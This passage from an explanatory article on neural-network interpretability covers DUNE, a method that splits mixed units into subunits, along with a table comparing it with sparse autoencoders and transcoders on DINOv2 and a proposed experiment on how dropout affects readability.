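Suppose a unit has a weight of 3 from a dog detector, 2 from a violin detector and 1 from a detector of brown surfaces. The method could create a dog subunit with weights of 3, 0 and 0.5, and a violin subunit with weights of 0, 2 and 0.5. For a brown dog, the subunits have values of 3.5 and 0.5, which add up to the original 4. For a brown violin, the values are 0.5 and 2.5, which add up to the original 3. In both cases, the rest of the network receives the same total as before.

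The table compares methods on DINOv2, a large image model. The coherence score measures how similar a unit's top-activating images are to one another. The prediction score measures how well a one-concept label predicts the unit's activation across all test images.

| Method | Coherence | Prediction | Classification accuracy | Variation reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 36.2 | 10.5 | 84.3% | 100% |
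| Sparse autoencoder with TopK | 47.6 | 26.7 | 82.2% | 88.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder with matching pursuit | 56.9 | 31.8 | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Transcoder | 35.8 | 17.2 | 79.7% | 82.2% |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 34.1 | 84.3% | 100% |

The perfect reproduction doesn't show that the subunits are meaningful. Weights of 1, 1 and 1 for one subunit and 2, 1 and 0 for the other would also add up exactly, but both subunits would respond to dogs and violins. The evidence that the subunits are meaningful comes from the coherence and prediction scores and an experiment on image captions. In that experiment, suppressing the subunits for an object removed it from the caption and preserved more of the other objects than suppressing the original units or sparse autoencoder features did.

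DUNE produces eight times as many units to interpret in this test. Many are active at once, some with negative values. In the example, the violin subunit has a value of 0.5 for a brown dog. Bağcı and colleagues note that subunits from different units may represent the same concept, because the method splits each unit separately. A network with many redundant mixed units, which dropout could produce, might therefore yield many copies of each subunit.

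### The missing comparison with dropout

None of these studies compared its method with networks trained at different dropout rates. Korznikov and colleagues' 35 models differ only in width and in the limit on active units. The most useful addition would be models trained on the same stories at dropout rates from 0 to 90%, scored in the same way and compared at equal prediction error. Equal error matters because a network that has lost weak features to heavy dropout may look easier to interpret.

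Such a test would need more than 100 units per model. With only 100, an increase in the score from 0.605 to 0.65 under 50% dropout would be within the margin of error. With 1,000 units per model, the margin on the difference would be about 0.02, but the experiment would still need several training runs to separate the effect of dropout from that of the random seed. It should also remove all units with the same label together.

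Training models with both dropout and TopK would test how the two methods' mechanisms differ. If these models had fewer duplicate units than models trained with dropout alone, but their units were equally readable, readability would not depend on the redundancy that dropout creates.
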